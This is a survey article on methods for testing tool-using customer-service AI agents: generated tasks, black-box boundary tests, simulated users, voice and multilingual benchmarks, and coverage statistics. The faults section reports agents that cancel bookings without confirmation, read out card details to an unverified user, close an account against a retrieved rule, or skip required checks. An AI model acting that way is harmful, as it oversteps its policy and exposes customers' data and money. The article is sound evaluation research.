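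To see how much difference the real applications made, the team gave two models a version of the tasks in which they only had to describe the changes. Scores rose by 6.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4.8 for Qwen3.5-Plus. The team concludes that scoring text alone overestimates agents. But in 7 of the 80 comparisons, the scores differed by an average of 77 points, enough to account for the whole increase. The team attributed these differences to failed executions, some of which may have been due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once in the main test. Another 13 comparisons differed by an average of 14 points, which the team attributed to a mismatch between the text and the real state.

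The checks also depend on what the system records. The published snapshot method for reminders lists only their names, so a reminder with the right name but the wrong date would look correct unless the task's checking program examined the date separately.

### How much should the request give away?

In all these methods the answer comes before the request, and it is easy to write a request that gives the answer away. Suppose the generator has chosen a call that adds "quiet room, away from elevators" to the special requests on hotel booking QX71. It could write any of these:

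| Request | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| "On booking QX71, set the special requests to 'quiet room, away from elevators'." | Copy the values into the call |
| "I'm a light sleeper. Could I have a room in Lisbon away from the elevators?" | Find the booking, then work out where the preference belongs |
| "Can you take care of my room in Lisbon?" | Ask what the traveller wants |

The first request requires almost no understanding from the agent. The second is a better test, but it has several correct solutions. The agent could search for the traveller's bookings, search for hotels in Lisbon, or ask for the booking reference. If the traveller has two bookings in Lisbon, the agent must ask which one. The third could mean adding a preference, changing the room or cancelling it, so the agent should not change anything until the traveller explains. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) separates requests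 like the third, which use verbs such as "handle" or "take care of", from requests where the action is clear but a detail is missing, such as whom to share a file with.

The IBM study has some evidence that the wording of test sentences affects how often agents make errors. A language model rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded. One low-rated example begins "Update my requester with time format as 14:14:14" and then lists eleven more arguments. Agents completed 92% of the cases rated 2 without errors, but only 65% of those rated 5. A tester who used only stilted sentences would therefore overestimate how well the agent performs.

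Some of that drop may come from faulty tests, though. Bandlamudi and colleagues had a second model write more natural sentences, and these represented the original calls less accurately. The comparison left out the least accurate sentences but kept those rated 4 out of 5 for accuracy, which could still have a missing or wrong value, such as an email address that the call needs but the user never gave. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) also reports that models often chose the wrong tools or arguments when they had to infer them from indirect requests.

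StateGen compares results instead of calls, so any program that produces the right values and data passes. This doesn't help with a vague request like "take care of my room", because the stored result matches only one of the things the traveller might have wanted. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a training study, the generator revises or discards tasks that are underspecified or that no check can verify. The remaining tasks have clear answers, but they exclude the vague requests that customer-service agents handle every day.

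A generator can keep a vague request if it also prepares the user's answer to the agent's clarifying question. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes a prompt for removing chosen arguments from a complete request and writing both the question and the answer. The agent should then ask first and make the correct call after the user answers.

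The missing detail must also be one that the agent needs. If the traveller has only one booking, leaving out its reference makes little difference to an agent that can look it up. *LHAW* (2026) tests this by removing parts of complete tasks and running agents on what is left to see whether they now fail. It then lets the agents question a simulated user who has the missing information, which helped more when two parts were missing than when one was.

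## How can an agent be tested when only its chat window is visible?

A company that buys a customer-service agent from a supplier may never see the agent's instructions, tools or database. It can still run a black-box test, which uses only the messages between the agent and a user. The tester has to find out what the agent does by talking to it, then judge from the replies whether it did the right thing.

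Chatbot developers have tested this way for years, but mostly on short exchanges. Botium, a common testing tool, sends a prepared message and checks whether the reply matches one on a list of acceptable replies. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, write that such tools rarely go beyond one request and one response, and have trouble recognizing correct replies that are worded unexpectedly.

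*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, July 2026, revised November) describes AgentEval, a system for longer conversations. AgentEval only needs to be able to reset the agent to its starting state and send it messages. A public chat window connected to live data is not enough, because if one test cancels a booking and nothing restores it, the next test has no booking to cancel.

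### Workflow boundaries

AgentEval looks for workflow boundaries, which are points where a correct agent must check something before it proceeds. Before cancelling a flight, for example, an airline's agent has to identify the booking, check that the policy allows the cancellation, and ask the customer to confirm. An agent that skips the last step may cancel a trip that the customer wanted to keep. Most of these points come several turns into a conversation, so a test has to continue the conversation long enough to reach them.

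AgentEval holds 12 exploratory conversations with the agent, each up to six turns long. A planner model selects what to explore, and a driver model plays the user. The first four conversations have fixed purposes: one to find out what the agent can do, two to follow happy paths, and one to check whether the agent behaves consistently.

A language model then reads all the conversations and labels every turn with a user action and an agent activity. An activity is the state that the agent's reply creates, such as `request_confirmation`. "Shall I go ahead?" and "Please reply yes to confirm" would get the same label, because they differ only in wording.

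Ordinary code turns the labels into a workflow graph. Each activity becomes a node, and an edge joins two activities if one directly followed the other in a conversation. The edge records how often this happened and what the user did in between. Suppose in one conversation the agent shows a reservation, asks for confirmation and reports that it has cancelled the flight, while in another it shows a reservation and refuses to cancel. The graph will fork after `show_reservation_details`. One branch leads to a refusal. The other leads to `request_confirmation` and then, along an edge marked with the user's "yes", to the completed cancellation.

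A graph of this kind can include routes that no conversation took. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) shows that if two activities can happen in either order, the graph contains a loop between them, even if each happens only once per case. An agent that sometimes asks for the reason before showing the booking, and sometimes after, would appear able to repeat the two steps indefinitely. AgentEval's test generator therefore uses the original conversations as well as the graph.

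### Two kinds of test

AgentEval's functional tests repeat workflows that the agent has already carried out. In one airline test, a customer asks to cancel booking AIXC49 because their plans have changed, then asks about another booking, HKEG34. The agent passes if it refuses the first cancellation and gives a policy reason, reports that the second booking is in business class and can be cancelled, and offers to cancel it. The tests reuse user IDs and booking codes from the exploratory conversations because the tester can't look up others in the database.

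The expected answers also come from those conversations, including any prices or statuses the agent stated. This works well for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of the agent still behaves like the old one. But an agent that quoted the same wrong fee during exploration and during the test would pass.

Boundary tests disturb a workflow at a chosen node. AgentEval takes a few nodes at a time and prompts a language model to write tests for them, such as requesting an action without its prerequisite, giving an ambiguous value, or continuing after the conversation seems to have ended. If the node is deep in a conversation, the test first replays the steps leading to it. AgentEval rejects a test that repeats an earlier one or cites exploratory conversations unrelated to the node.

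One boundary test targets `show_reservation_details`. The user gives a user ID and says "show me the details of my reservation" before either side has identified the reservation. The agent passes if it asks for the reservation ID or offers to look it up, and fails if it shows any details. This expectation is debatable, because if the customer had only one booking, an agent that used the user ID to find and display it would fail without having done anything obviously wrong.

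A simulated user carries out each test, and a separate LLM judge decides from the conversation alone whether the agent passed.

### How well AgentEval covers an agent

Lin and colleagues tested four agents from tau3-bench, which adds a banking domain to the airline, retail and telecom domains of tau2-bench. The agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash. For each agent, AgentEval generated up to 50 functional and 50 boundary tests, and the team repeated the whole process five times. The banking agent got a larger exploration budget because it offers more services.

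A language model acting as an auditor measured the results. It had access to each agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls, all hidden from AgentEval, and to a list of 30 to 45 documented behaviours per agent. Lin and colleagues chose GLM-5.2 as the auditor after comparing several models with a human expert on 26 airline tests.

The functional tests gave these average results:

| Agent | Valid tests | Documented behaviours covered | False-alarm rate |
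|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 97% | 95% | 5% |
| Retail | 87% | 95% | 1% |
| Telecom | 89% | 87% | 6% |
| Banking | 89% | 72% | 4% |

This is good coverage for an agent that AgentEval had explored only through a dozen or so short conversations. The planned opening to the exploration contributed little. Removing it lowered coverage by three percentage points for three of the agents and raised it by three points for the retail agent.

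Depending on the agent, 89% to 98% of the boundary tests were valid, and false-alarm rates were 3% to 7%. The average number of distinct boundaries tested ranged from 38.8 for telecom to 46.0 for airline. These counts measure how varied the tests were. Nobody has a complete list of each agent's boundaries, so the share that AgentEval found is unknown. With at most 50 tests, the count can't exceed 50, and the auditor counts two tests of one rule separately if the user tries to get around it in different ways.

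To test whether the graph helped, Lin and colleagues generated boundary tests from the conversations alone, from the conversations with a randomly chosen turn to disturb, and from the conversations with a written summary of the graph. They report that not targeting the graph's nodes lowered the count by 2.0 to 7.0 boundaries in every agent, so targeting them gave a consistent but modest gain. The first version of the paper, which used one run per configuration and an older model, described the gap as large.

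### Faults in real and altered agents

The tests found real faults in all four agents, including some that would matter a great deal to a customer:

- A user asked to cancel a business-class round trip, intending to withdraw the request in the next message. The airline agent cancelled the $8,872 booking at once, without asking for confirmation.
- A user activating a replacement debit card gave the wrong last four digits, expiry date and security code. The banking agent read out the correct ones.
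- A user asked to close a credit-card account while a replacement card was in transit. The banking agent closed it, although its own search of the knowledge base had returned the rule forbidding this.
- A user exchanged a $94.01 kettle for one costing $102.02. The retail agent gave the difference as $7.01 instead of $8.01.

The first three came from boundary tests and the last from a functional test.

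Because real faults were rare, the team also planted some, a technique that software developers call mutation testing. They either edited a reply in a recorded conversation or altered the agent itself:

| Planted fault | Detected on average |
|---|---|
| An edited reply, such as one that skips confirmation | 74.3 of 89 |
| A changed rule in the agent's policy | 28.0 of 32 |
| A tool that returns or writes wrong data | 17.0 of 29 |

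The test conditions favoured AgentEval because Lin and colleagues designed each fault to be visible in the conversation and, for the altered agents, ran only the tests related to that fault. Tool faults were still the hardest to catch, and two results in the first version of the paper help explain why. Of the relevant tests, 8 of 14 detected a search tool that inflated fares, but only 1 of 10 detected a lookup tool that doubled the price of an existing reservation. In the second case, the agent quoted the wrong price at first, but the reservation change used the true price from the database, so the final total was usually right.

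### Why low false-alarm rates can still mean many false reports

Despite those low false-alarm rates, Lin and colleagues confirmed only 57% of the reported faults they checked by hand, all of which both the judge and the auditor had classed as genuine. They confirmed 43 of 69 from functional tests and 43 of 81 from boundary tests.

One reason is that the two figures have different denominators. The false-alarm rate is

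FAR = FP / (FP + TN)

where FP is the number of runs in which the agent was right but the judge failed it, and TN is the number in which the agent was right and the judge passed it. The rate therefore shows what happens when the agent behaves correctly, which it usually does. Suppose the agent behaves correctly in 950 of 1,000 runs and the judge wrongly fails 4% of them. That makes 38 false alarms. Even if the judge catches every one of the 50 faulty runs, 38 of its 88 reports are false.

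The effect is worse with a less accurate judge. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a small model that saw only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If 5% of all runs were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The other reason is that the auditor makes mistakes too. It had accepted all 150 reports as real faults, so the 64 that the team could not confirm aren't counted in the false-alarm rates. A company using AgentEval on a supplier's agent would have no auditor, so it would also receive the kind of false alarms that the auditor set aside here. It should treat each report as a possible fault for a person to investigate.

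### Extracting rules from the agent's replies

Some false reports come from the test rather than the judge. In *AdaT²*, an October study by largely the same group, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an auditor compare AgentEval's boundary tests with each agent's policy, tools and knowledge base. Between 22% and 36% of the tests expected behaviour that seemed reasonable but that none of these materials defined. The reservation-details test may have the same flaw.

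Their new system, AdaT², keeps the exploratory conversations but replaces the graph with written statements taken from the agent's replies. For example, one airline statement is that all flights in a reservation must stay in the same cabin class. These statements give the test generator the expected behaviour, so it doesn't have to guess what a correct agent would do at a node. This assumes that the agent followed its policy when it replied.

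AdaT² writes a plain test for each statement, then creates further tests by combining statements with 91 general instructions, such as "omit one required input". Many combinations make no sense. A cabin change has no amount to set to zero, for example. The system therefore learns which instructions are worth trying, and scores instruction k as

score(k) = q(θₖ) × q(μₖ) × 0.5^mₖ

Here θₖ is the chance that the instruction produces a test, μₖ is the average reward for those tests, and mₖ is the number of times the system has tried the instruction. The function q gives an optimistic estimate so that instructions with little history get tried, and the last factor halves the score after each use. The reward is 1 if the agent passes the test, 0.5 if the verdict is unclear and 0 if the agent fails.

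AdaT² rewards tests that the agent passes because a failure often means that the test is faulty. This could lead it to avoid instructions that expose real faults, but in the experiments, tests made with instructions still accounted for 10 of the 12 faults that AdaT² found and a human expert confirmed. The scoring mainly saved effort. To write 50 such tests for the airline agent, AdaT² needed 52 attempts on average, compared with about 75 when it chose combinations at random. The tests were valid about equally often either way.

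The study compared AdaT² with AgentEval and with a simple baseline that asked a model to write boundary tests straight from the conversations:

| | AdaT² | AgentEval | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests whose expected behaviour the agent's materials define | 63–83% | 48–68% | 52–79% |
| Planted airline policy faults detected | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Planted retail policy faults detected | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

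The expert also confirmed all 12 of the AdaT² reports that the auditor had accepted, but only 6 of the 13 from AgentEval. The comparison has several weaknesses. AdaT² ran more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, the team used its own re-implementation of AgentEval, and the expert was one of the authors and knew which system had produced each report. The simple baseline's results may be more informative. It detected seven planted faults in total, the same number as AgentEval, so there is little reason to think the graph is essential.

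AdaT² and AgentEval usually test only one side of a boundary. Under the cabin-class rule, for example, the agent should refuse a request to move a single flight to economy but may accept a request to move all of them. An agent that refused every cabin change would pass a test that made only the first request. In each domain, the two systems covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries they reached.

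### Faults that never reach the reply

A judge that reads only the agent's messages can't find a fault that never appears in them. This is the main limit of black-box testing, and better tests can't remove it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the AgentEval paper and give the example of a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund while the agent's reply stays correct. The judge passed such runs, but the auditor, which could see the database, found the fault.

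Mohammadi measured this limit by planting six types of fault in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A model judging only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the text was identical. Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

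A correct result can also hide a fault. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) found that in 8% to 17% of airline runs with state-changing calls, agents skipped a required check but still reached the right outcome. This error is visible only in the tool calls. A black-box tester might expose the same weakness with a customer who lies about the booking date, but only if the tester knows the real date.

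## Who plays the user, and does it behave like one?

Any test that runs as a live conversation needs someone to play the customer. A program nearly always does this, because a test can require too many conversations for people to be practical. ThinkingBox, for example, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 conversations per agent. An agent's score depends partly on how the program playing the customer behaves.

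### Scripts, personas and disclosure rules

The simplest simulated user is a fixed script, which sends the same messages in the same order whatever the agent replies. It costs almost nothing and makes runs easy to compare, but it can't adjust if, say, the agent asks for an arrival date when the next scripted message is a booking reference.

A language model playing the user can respond to whatever the agent asks. In tau-bench, the model gets a paragraph describing the customer's goal and sometimes their personality. In one retail task, a "detail-oriented" customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, they want to exchange only the thermostat. But the model decides how much of this to share and when. It may reveal everything in its first message or make up an order number.

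ThinkingBox limits both risks with disclosure rules. Li and colleagues wrote a fixed opening message for each task and had GPT-5.4-mini write the rest of the customer's messages from a short list of facts. Its instructions include these:

- Copy names, dates, numbers and IDs exactly from the list or the earlier conversation.
- Answer only what the agent has just asked, and volunteer nothing else.
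- If there is nothing to answer with, reply "I don't know".
- Refuse to do the agent's work, such as drafting text.

The model sees the conversation but not the tool calls, the database or the checks, so it can't pass on hints from them.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional rules for the banking tasks now in tau3-bench. For example, if the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests express delivery. If the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Such rules let a tester introduce a difficulty at a chosen moment and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

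### A traveller who says too much

Disclosure rules matter because a user who volunteers everything does part of the agent's job. Here are two travellers who want the same quiet hotel room:

| | Traveller who volunteers everything | Traveller who answers only what the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "Please add 'away from elevators and ice machines' to booking QX71. I confirm the change." | "Could I have a quiet room for my stay?" |
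| Finding the booking | The agent copies the reference | The agent has to ask for the reference |
| Recording the preference | The agent copies the wording | The agent has to ask what the traveller means by "quiet" |
| Getting consent, if the policy requires it | The agent already has it | The agent has to ask before it changes anything |

The correct database entry is the same in both cases. But an agent that guesses missing details, or changes bookings without asking, could pass with the first traveller and fail with the second. The second conversation is also longer, which gives the agent more chances to lose track.

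How much a simulated user should reveal depends on how real people behave. Some customers give every detail at once, so a test made up only of reluctant ones would also be unrealistic.

### What happens when people take over

Two studies from early 2026 replaced tau-bench's simulated customer with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether one simulated user can represent different groups of people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with many models.

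| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, all in the United States |
| Tasks | 18 retail tasks | 165 retail and airline tasks |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Simulated users | GPT-4o, plus three other models in a separate comparison | 31 models |

Both teams found that simulated customers are too polite. Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to measure how often certain kinds of message occurred. These are the results for GPT-4o:

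| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a complete sentence and added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order number. The conversation took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the human, partly because the agent's first attempt to identify the human failed.

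Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulated customer used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often as people did. But the number of messages and their average length were similar, so a tester who compared only those would have thought the simulation was accurate.

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the model's rate m with the human rate h:

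score = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

Identical rates score 100. GPT-4o scores about 7 for very short messages (100 × 2 × 1 / 30) and about 48 for politeness. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviour with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the model match those with people, and the other measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

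### Does it change the agent's score?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It completed more with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or play roles. The team attributes this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic.

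The team describes simulated users as an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show frustration. This explanation is reasonable, but people also make mistakes of their own. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user, and judged that the customer alone had caused 62.2% and 40.0% of the failures respectively. Some of the human errors may come from the experiment itself, since participants can misread a task sheet that a customer who knows what they want wouldn't need.

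The gap in average success was smaller in their own study. They had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent succeeded with the simulated user in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs. The average with the simulated user was therefore 50%, and with participants in the United States it was 45.2%. But the average concealed larger differences. On the tasks where the agent had always failed, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of runs, it managed only 39.0%. The team summarized these gaps as a calibration error:

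E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The gaps at the two levels above are 30.8 and 21.0 percentage points, and the weighted average over all six levels is 15.1 points.

Even a perfect simulated user would have some calibration error here. Five runs give only a rough success rate, and a task that fails five times may simply have been unlucky. The success rates for different groups of people don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the simulated runs:

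| Group in the United States | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The difference in success remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from the group with only 22 participants. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries. A simulated user whose average success rate is about right for one group can therefore overestimate another group's by more than ten percentage points.

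The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the user. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point difference between two agents would therefore mean little if they were tested with different simulated users.

Better instructions have only partly helped. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated user to be less polite. This lowered the calibration error for speakers of African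 American Vernacular English and for participants in India and Kenya, but raised it for speakers of Standard American English and for participants in Nigeria. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

All the models in these experiments are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may imitate customers better, but testers can't assume so, because Zhou and colleagues found that generally more capable models reliably behaved more realistically only in the GPT family. They also used a judge model to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause.

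### Audits that find few errors

Other teams have instead checked simulated users by looking for messages that break the rules of the task. Shi and colleagues took two conversations for each of their 97 banking tasks and had two people with customer-service expertise label every message from the simulated user, which ran on GPT-5.2. The annotators looked for critical errors, such as made-up identification details or contradictory demands, that could make even a correct agent fail. Only 4 of the 194 conversations (about 2%) contained one.

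Li and colleagues carried out a much larger audit of ThinkingBox. They collected 19,390 messages that the simulated user had written after the opening request, from conversations with 15 agents. Two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled each message separately. They called a message "ungrounded" if it contradicted the task's facts or the earlier conversation, or added an unsupported claim that could affect the outcome, such as an invented order number. When the judges disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. The final labels were:

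| Label | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 18,106 | 93.38% |
| Ungrounded | 1,227 | 6.33% |
| Still disputed after debate | 57 | 0.29% |

Two people then reviewed 60 messages with each of the first two labels, without knowing what the judges had decided. Both agreed with all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30. If half of the "ungrounded" labels are wrong, the real rate of ungrounded messages could be nearer 3%. It could also be higher than 6%, because with a sample of 60, the confidence interval for the accuracy of the "grounded" labels goes down to 94%. If 6% of those labels were wrong, the judges would have missed more than 1,000 ungrounded messages.

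The audit's definition can also miss repeated errors. If the simulated user invents a fact and repeats it later, the repetition can count as grounded because the fact is now part of the conversation. Of the conversations with at least one such follow-up message, 9.8% contained an ungrounded one.

The rate was 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% in those with GPT-5.2, although the same model played the customer with the same instructions. Identical instructions therefore do not guarantee that every agent gets an equally reliable customer. One possible reason for the difference is that some agents ask for more details that the simulated user doesn't have. The human reviewers did not check enough messages to confirm the rates for individual agents.

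### Following instructions and behaving like a customer

The audits tested whether the simulated user stuck to its facts and goal, while the human studies tested whether it behaved as people do, so their findings don't contradict each other. GPT-4o's polite sentence about the air purifier would pass an audit because it contains no false information, but the human participant typed only a name and ZIP code.

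People often caused the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined, so a simulated user that never makes mistakes is unrealistic. Li and colleagues deliberately left such behaviour out of ThinkingBox, where the customer never intentionally misremembers a fact, changes their mind or stops cooperating. This makes agents easier to compare and a failed run more likely to be the agent's fault, but the scores measure how agents do with an unusually dependable customer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack the informal language, grammatical mistakes and differences in expertise found in real conversations.

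The simulated user caused 40% of the failures in the retail study, while only 2% of the banking conversations had critical user errors. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of failed conversations and the second is a share of all conversations, including successful ones. The retail study also used GPT-4o, a much older model, as the customer. An audit of one simulated user is therefore little evidence about another, and a tester who changes the model or its instructions needs to repeat the audit.

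Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users, the tester has more reason to trust the larger simulated test.

### Callers

On the phone, a simulated customer also has to speak clearly enough for the agent to understand. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare staff support and IT support. Its simulated caller transcribes the agent's speech, uses GPT-5.1 to write a reply, and reads it out in a synthetic voice.

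Each caller has a goal, a persona and a decision tree that settles its choices in advance. For instance, it might accept an earlier flight if the price difference is under $200, and decline otherwise. Without the tree, the caller might accept the flight in one run and decline it in the next, but the test has only one expected final database.

Before scoring a conversation, a judge model looks for five kinds of caller error: requesting extra changes, repeating a request that the agent has already fulfilled, leaving out necessary information, departing from the decision tree, and hanging up too early. Another model checks that the caller pronounced names and codes correctly. In tests of four agents, 12.0% of conversations failed validation and had to be rerun, nearly always because of the caller's behaviour rather than its speech. Hanging up too early was the most common error, appearing in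 63.9% of the conversations that the behaviour judge rejected. For example, a caller might give the agent information and end the call before the agent could use it. Rejected conversations don't count towards the scores, but if an agent's confusing questions caused the caller's error, rerunning the conversation could hide a weakness in the agent.

Seven reviewers also listened to 50 airline calls and approved all of them as plausible, natural-sounding and faithful to the caller's goal. Plausibility is a weak test, though, because a plausible remark may still be one that most customers would not make. Bogavelli and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly for its realism in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it scored 73.5 on the index. But its calibration error there was 17 points, the highest of the eight proprietary models in the main results.

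An agent that takes speech can also make a correct-looking call with the wrong arguments because it misheard the caller. One misheard character in a confirmation code can make a lookup fail. Seven of the agents convert speech to text before a language model sees it. Those that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of names, codes and similar details completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. When the caller had a French accent, task completion for these seven agents fell by an average of 10 percentage points. The three agents that work directly from speech to speech showed no significant loss of accuracy. The team used a different voice for the accent, so some of the effect may come from the voice.

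These callers are still easier to deal with than many real ones. They speak only English, probably hesitate less than people do, and don't systematically interrupt the agent.

### Other languages

Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted tau2-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. They translated different parts of the test separately to find out which ones cause difficulty:

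| What is in the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the English original) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, policy and database | 51% |

The figure for tool descriptions covers two agents and the others cover three, so the steps are not exactly comparable. With everything translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. A company that tests its agent only in English could overestimate how well it will serve customers in other languages, especially if its policies and records are also in those languages.

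The one-point drop from translating only the conversation may understate the agent's difficulty, because the simulated customer, which ran on Qwen3-235B, changed language too. Nguyen and colleagues caution that any difference may reflect the customer's behaviour as well as the agent's. If the customer became more forthcoming in Thai, for example, that could make up for an agent that understood Thai less well. Native speakers reviewed samples of the translated material and found few serious errors, but an accurate translation of a task doesn't ensure that the simulated customer writes as a Thai customer would.

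## Which tests are enough?

A tester can generate conversations indefinitely, so they have to decide when they have enough. Developers of ordinary software often look at line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Tests can't find a mistake in the line that calculates a refund, for example, unless at least one of them runs it.

Line coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly tests exercise an agent, because the agent's behaviour depends mostly on a model and its written instructions. The program around the model may be only a short loop that relays messages and tool calls. One conversation about a hotel room could run nearly every line of that loop, even if no test involved a refund. Deleting the refund rule from the instructions would change what the agent does but not its line coverage. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that count what the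 agent does rather than which lines run.

### Tools, paths and other kinds of coverage

The simplest measure is tool coverage, the number of tools the agent invoked during the tests divided by the number available. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a March report on a testing framework of the same name, gives the example of an agent that has 10 tools but invokes only 3, for a coverage of 0.30. The tests would miss any faults in the other seven.

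However, one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. A single lookup of a valid booking covers the lookup tool, even if no test tries a wrong reference or a booking that the customer has already cancelled. AgentAssay therefore has four further measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Path coverage | Different sequences of actions and tool calls in the tests, relative to an estimate of how many are possible |
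| State coverage | Different situations that the agent has been in, such as its place in the workflow and the information it has collected |
| Boundary coverage | The share of extreme argument values, such as zero or the longest permitted text, that the tests have tried |
| Model coverage | The share of the language models the agent should support that the tests have used |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take. Bhardwaj estimates the number with a formula from ecology called Chao1, which infers how many species a survey has missed from how many it saw only once or twice:

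estimated total = d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the tests have produced 20 different paths, 8 of them once and 4 twice. The estimated total is 28, so path coverage is 20/28, or 71%. A useful new test can lower coverage. If the next run takes a path that no earlier run took, the estimated total rises to about 31 and coverage falls to 67%.

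State coverage is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different states seen and λ is the number expected for that type of agent. The tester has to estimate λ from earlier runs, so two teams could give the same tests different scores. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so a low score on any one of them reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, four scores of 1.0 and one of 0.1 give 0.63 instead of 0.82.

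Bhardwaj expects tests with higher coverage to find more faults. The published experiments planted no faults, so they can't confirm this.

### Deciding whether a new version is worse

A tester also has to decide how often to repeat each test, because an agent can pass once and fail the next time. This matters most in regression testing, where a small drop in the pass rate could be due to a new fault or to chance. AgentAssay gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate, and the agent passes only if the whole interval is at or above the required rate.

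Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 100 runs, it starts at about 83%, which is still too low. After 200, it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a regression only if the drop in success rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester chose.

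Hundreds of runs per test can be expensive, so AgentAssay can also check after each run whether the results so far are enough to pass or fail the agent, and stop if they are. Bhardwaj tried this with older models such as GPT-5.2 on short tasks in e-commerce, customer support and programming. The method needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100. But the agents passed every run, which is the quickest way to reach approval. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

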